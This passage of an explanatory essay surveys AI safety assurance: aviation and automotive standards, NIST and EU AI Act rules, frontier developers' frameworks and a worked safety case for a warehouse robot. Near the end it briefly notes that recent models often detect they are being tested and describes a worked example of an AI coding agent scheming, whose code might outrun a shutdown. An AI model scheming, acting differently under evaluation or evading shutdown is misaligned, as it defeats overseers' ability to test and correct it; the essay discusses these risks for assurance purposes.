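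This exhaustive check doesn't cover situations that fall between the table's entries. An earlier version of the method did cover some of these, using verifiers such as Reluplex to check whole boxes of situations, but only for a restricted set. The full tables for real aircraft are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this experiment. "Correct" here means "the same as the original table", so the new system will repeat any bad advice the table contains.

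### An unfinished standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. Their draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), applies only up to level C and only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It relies mainly on statistical targets and states that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

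The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

EASA's regulations are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which adapt the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The public could comment until March 2026, and EASA had not responded as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present.

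The US regulator, the FAA, has started with individual products. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers work and not enough on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This concern is reasonable, because a careful process makes mistakes less likely but doesn't show how often the finished network will fail.

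In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool used in certification may not need approval if something independent fully checks its output. On that principle, a manufacturer could use an AI model to write proofs without certifying the model, as long as a proof checker that regulators trusted checked every proof.

### Road vehicles

Under ISO 21448, which classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and safe or unsafe, carmakers also convert a limit on harm into an amount of testing. Suppose a developer will accept one injury per 10 million hours of driving from needless braking. Another car is close behind in one in ten of these events, its driver fails to stop in one in ten of those, and somebody is hurt in one in ten of the resulting collisions. One needless braking in 1,000 therefore causes an injury, so the car may brake needlessly at most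 once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours of driving without any needless braking would show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit.

The calculation makes the testing feasible, but it relies heavily on the three estimates of one in ten. If another car is close behind half the time, as it might be in city traffic, the developer needs 150,000 hours instead.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components of a vehicle. Developers must derive safety requirements for each component, justify their choice of training data and argue that the evidence is sufficient, but they choose the targets themselves. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

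*Science of Safe AI* lists UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, among the main efforts in this area. The standard requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the testing methods. Its most useful idea is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a specific claim in the safety case. For example, if the claim is that a car enters a closed lane less than once in 1,000 closures, the developer keeps counting such entries after release. If the claim proves false, the developer must correct the argument as well as the car, because something in the original reasoning was wrong.

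A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated cars sets an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is a little over a third of the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Showing that cars meet the limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers also have to rely on simulation, audits and monitoring after release.

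### NIST and the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups this work under the name TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 recommends TEVV throughout a system's life and treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for every other desirable quality. The framework is voluntary, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so a company can follow NIST's advice fully and still set itself an easy target. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on TEVV, which it hopes standards bodies will develop further.

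The EU AI Act is legally binding, but it also leaves the targets to developers, and Articles 9 and 15 don't mention proof. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to withstand errors, faults and attempts to manipulate it. The provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions.

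This wording combines an estimate with validation. The word "prior" means that developers must choose the threshold before seeing the results, and the reference to the intended purpose means that the threshold must relate to what users need. For example, the developer of a sepsis alarm might commit to catching at least 60% of cases before doctors suspect an infection, with 95% confidence. However, the Act does not define what makes a threshold probabilistic or specify how much confidence is enough, so a developer could report a single percentage from 50 patients and argue that it had complied.

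European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, but they are behind schedule, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft follow their own sectors' rules, and regulators are to add the same requirements to those rules.

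### Frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. A company that signs this chapter defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and states in advance which tiers it would accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and allows a safety margin. The estimate may be a probability, a score or a description in words.

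Companies' own safety frameworks work in much the same way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no probability for such harm. Thresholds usually describe an ability, such as giving a person with basic training significant help in making a biological weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed such a threshold, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

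Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that companies should set limits on risk and use them to choose capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the thresholds because risk estimates are still too unreliable. This is sensible while models remain below the thresholds, because a company can test whether a model is able to do something. Even then, failing a test shows inability only if the model performed as well as it could, and recent models often detect that they are being tested. Once a model passes a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards will hold against determined attackers, which random sampling cannot establish.

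No frontier framework depends on a proof about the model. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda published in May 2025, treats formal guarantees for large AI systems as a research problem, not evidence developers can already offer. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope to change this, but so far their methods apply mostly to the software around a model.

### A safety case for the warehouse robot

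*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a fact that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. Large claims break down into smaller ones until each smaller claim has its own evidence.

Suppose the owner of the warehouse robot wants to let it work among people. A neural network now detects people in the robot's path and sends its output to the monitor that controls the brakes. The main claim is that the robot will drive into someone less than once in 100,000 hours.

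| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | If the network detects a person in time, the robot stops before reaching them | Proof, assuming a wet floor |
| Detection network | It misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in the robot's path | 30,000 staged encounters with no misses |
| Whole system | Someone gets in the robot's way less than once in ten hours | 80 such events in a 1,000-hour trial in the warehouse, with a supervisor ready to stop the robot |

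Multiplying the claimed rates of one encounter in ten hours and one miss in 10,000 encounters gives one collision in 100,000 hours. The 80 events in the trial correspond to an upper 95% limit of about 96 in 1,000 hours, just under the rate of one in ten hours required for the argument to hold.

The trial also tests the proof's assumptions. The original proof assumed that obstacles stay still, but the supervisor will soon see people walking towards the robot. On a wet floor, the robot needs 2.41 metres and up to 2.2 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second. Someone approaching at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3.3 metres in that time, so the monitor must start braking when they are 5.7 metres away. The engineers can easily prove this new version, but they then have to repeat the 30,000 staged encounters at the longer distance, where people appear smaller in the camera image and the network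 may miss more of them.

### How doubt accumulates

None of the three claims is certain. The brakes may be weaker than the proof assumes, the staged encounters may have been lucky, and the trial may have taken place in a quiet season. Suppose that the engineers are 95% confident in each claim and that their doubts are independent. The probability that all three claims are true is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

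or 86%. With ten such claims it would be 60%. To be 95% confident in all three, the engineers would need about 98.3% confidence in each.

The doubts may well be related. If the warehouse is busier and dustier in December, for example, people will get in the way more often and the camera will miss more of them. The engineers can add up the doubts without assuming they are independent. With three doubts of 5%, the total doubt is at most 15%, so their confidence in the whole argument is at least 85%. If all three doubts come from a single cause, their confidence could be as high as 95%.

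A failed claim doesn't mean the robot is dangerous, because a robot with weaker brakes than expected may still never hit anyone. The 86% therefore measures confidence in the argument, and confidence that the robot is safe could reasonably be higher.

### Do such numbers mean anything?

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. The 95% for the detection network comes from a statistical test, but even there, 95% confidence is not strictly a 95% probability that the claim is true. The 95% for the proof's assumptions is only somebody's opinion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods can give implausible results and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice.

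The calculation can also give a higher figure for a less thorough safety case. If the engineers leave out the claim about the brakes, the remaining two steps give 90% instead of 86%, although the robot is the same and they know less about it. A hazard that nobody has thought of doesn't lower the figure.

Supporters answer, as defenders of Bayesian priors do, that a judgement is easier to challenge once it is written down. The arithmetic also corrects the common mistake of feeling as sure of a long argument as of its individual steps, and it shows where more work would help. Raising confidence in one claim from 95% to 99% raises overall confidence from 86% to 89%, while the same effort spent on a claim at 70% might achieve far more.

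These figures are least useful for very rare failures. If the engineers are 86% sure that the robot meets its target and know nothing else, the other 14% could include a robot that hits someone every hour. Their 1,000 hours without a collision rule that out, but not a rate of one in 1,000 hours, which would produce a clean trial more than a third of the time. To support a target of one in 100,000 hours, they would need either much less doubt or an argument that the robot would still be fairly safe if a claim in the safety case were false. A bumper that cuts the power on contact would help, because it doesn't depend on the camera. On balance, such figures are useful for comparing designs and finding weak steps, but a regulator shouldn't approve a robot on the basis of an 86% score.

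Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, puts more weight on looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater for the claim about the detection network is that people kneeling behind a pallet may look like boxes. The engineers can test for this, fix it or explain why they accept the risk. A reviewer learns much more from a list of defeaters than from a percentage, although the list is no more likely to account for a hazard that nobody thought of.

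### Safety cases that nobody understands

A safety case can also be complete on paper but worthless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire and left more than 40% of the hazards it identified unresolved. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

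AI increases this risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies release models under time pressure and increasingly use AI to produce safety documents, which may read well even if nobody understands the system. In the past, writing a good safety case showed that the writers understood the subject. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers should also have to show that they can explain the argument, predict what would happen in new circumstances, and revise their view when the evidence changes. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

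In one worked example of a safety case, a fictional robot manufacturer wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The example covers the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Part of the safety case was the claim that the company could shut the agent down if it misbehaved. Examining this claim showed that a shutdown might come too late, because the agent's code could already be running in robots that customers had bought.

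For a company in this position, the best evidence about the model would come from its developer, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently offer customers a model safety case to build on. Lee and colleagues add that the developer may update the model and the customer can't control this. If the robot manufacturer's argument relies on tests of one version, an update can invalidate it. The manufacturer could ask for a contract that fixes the version, or it could rerun its tests after every update, provided the developer announces each one.
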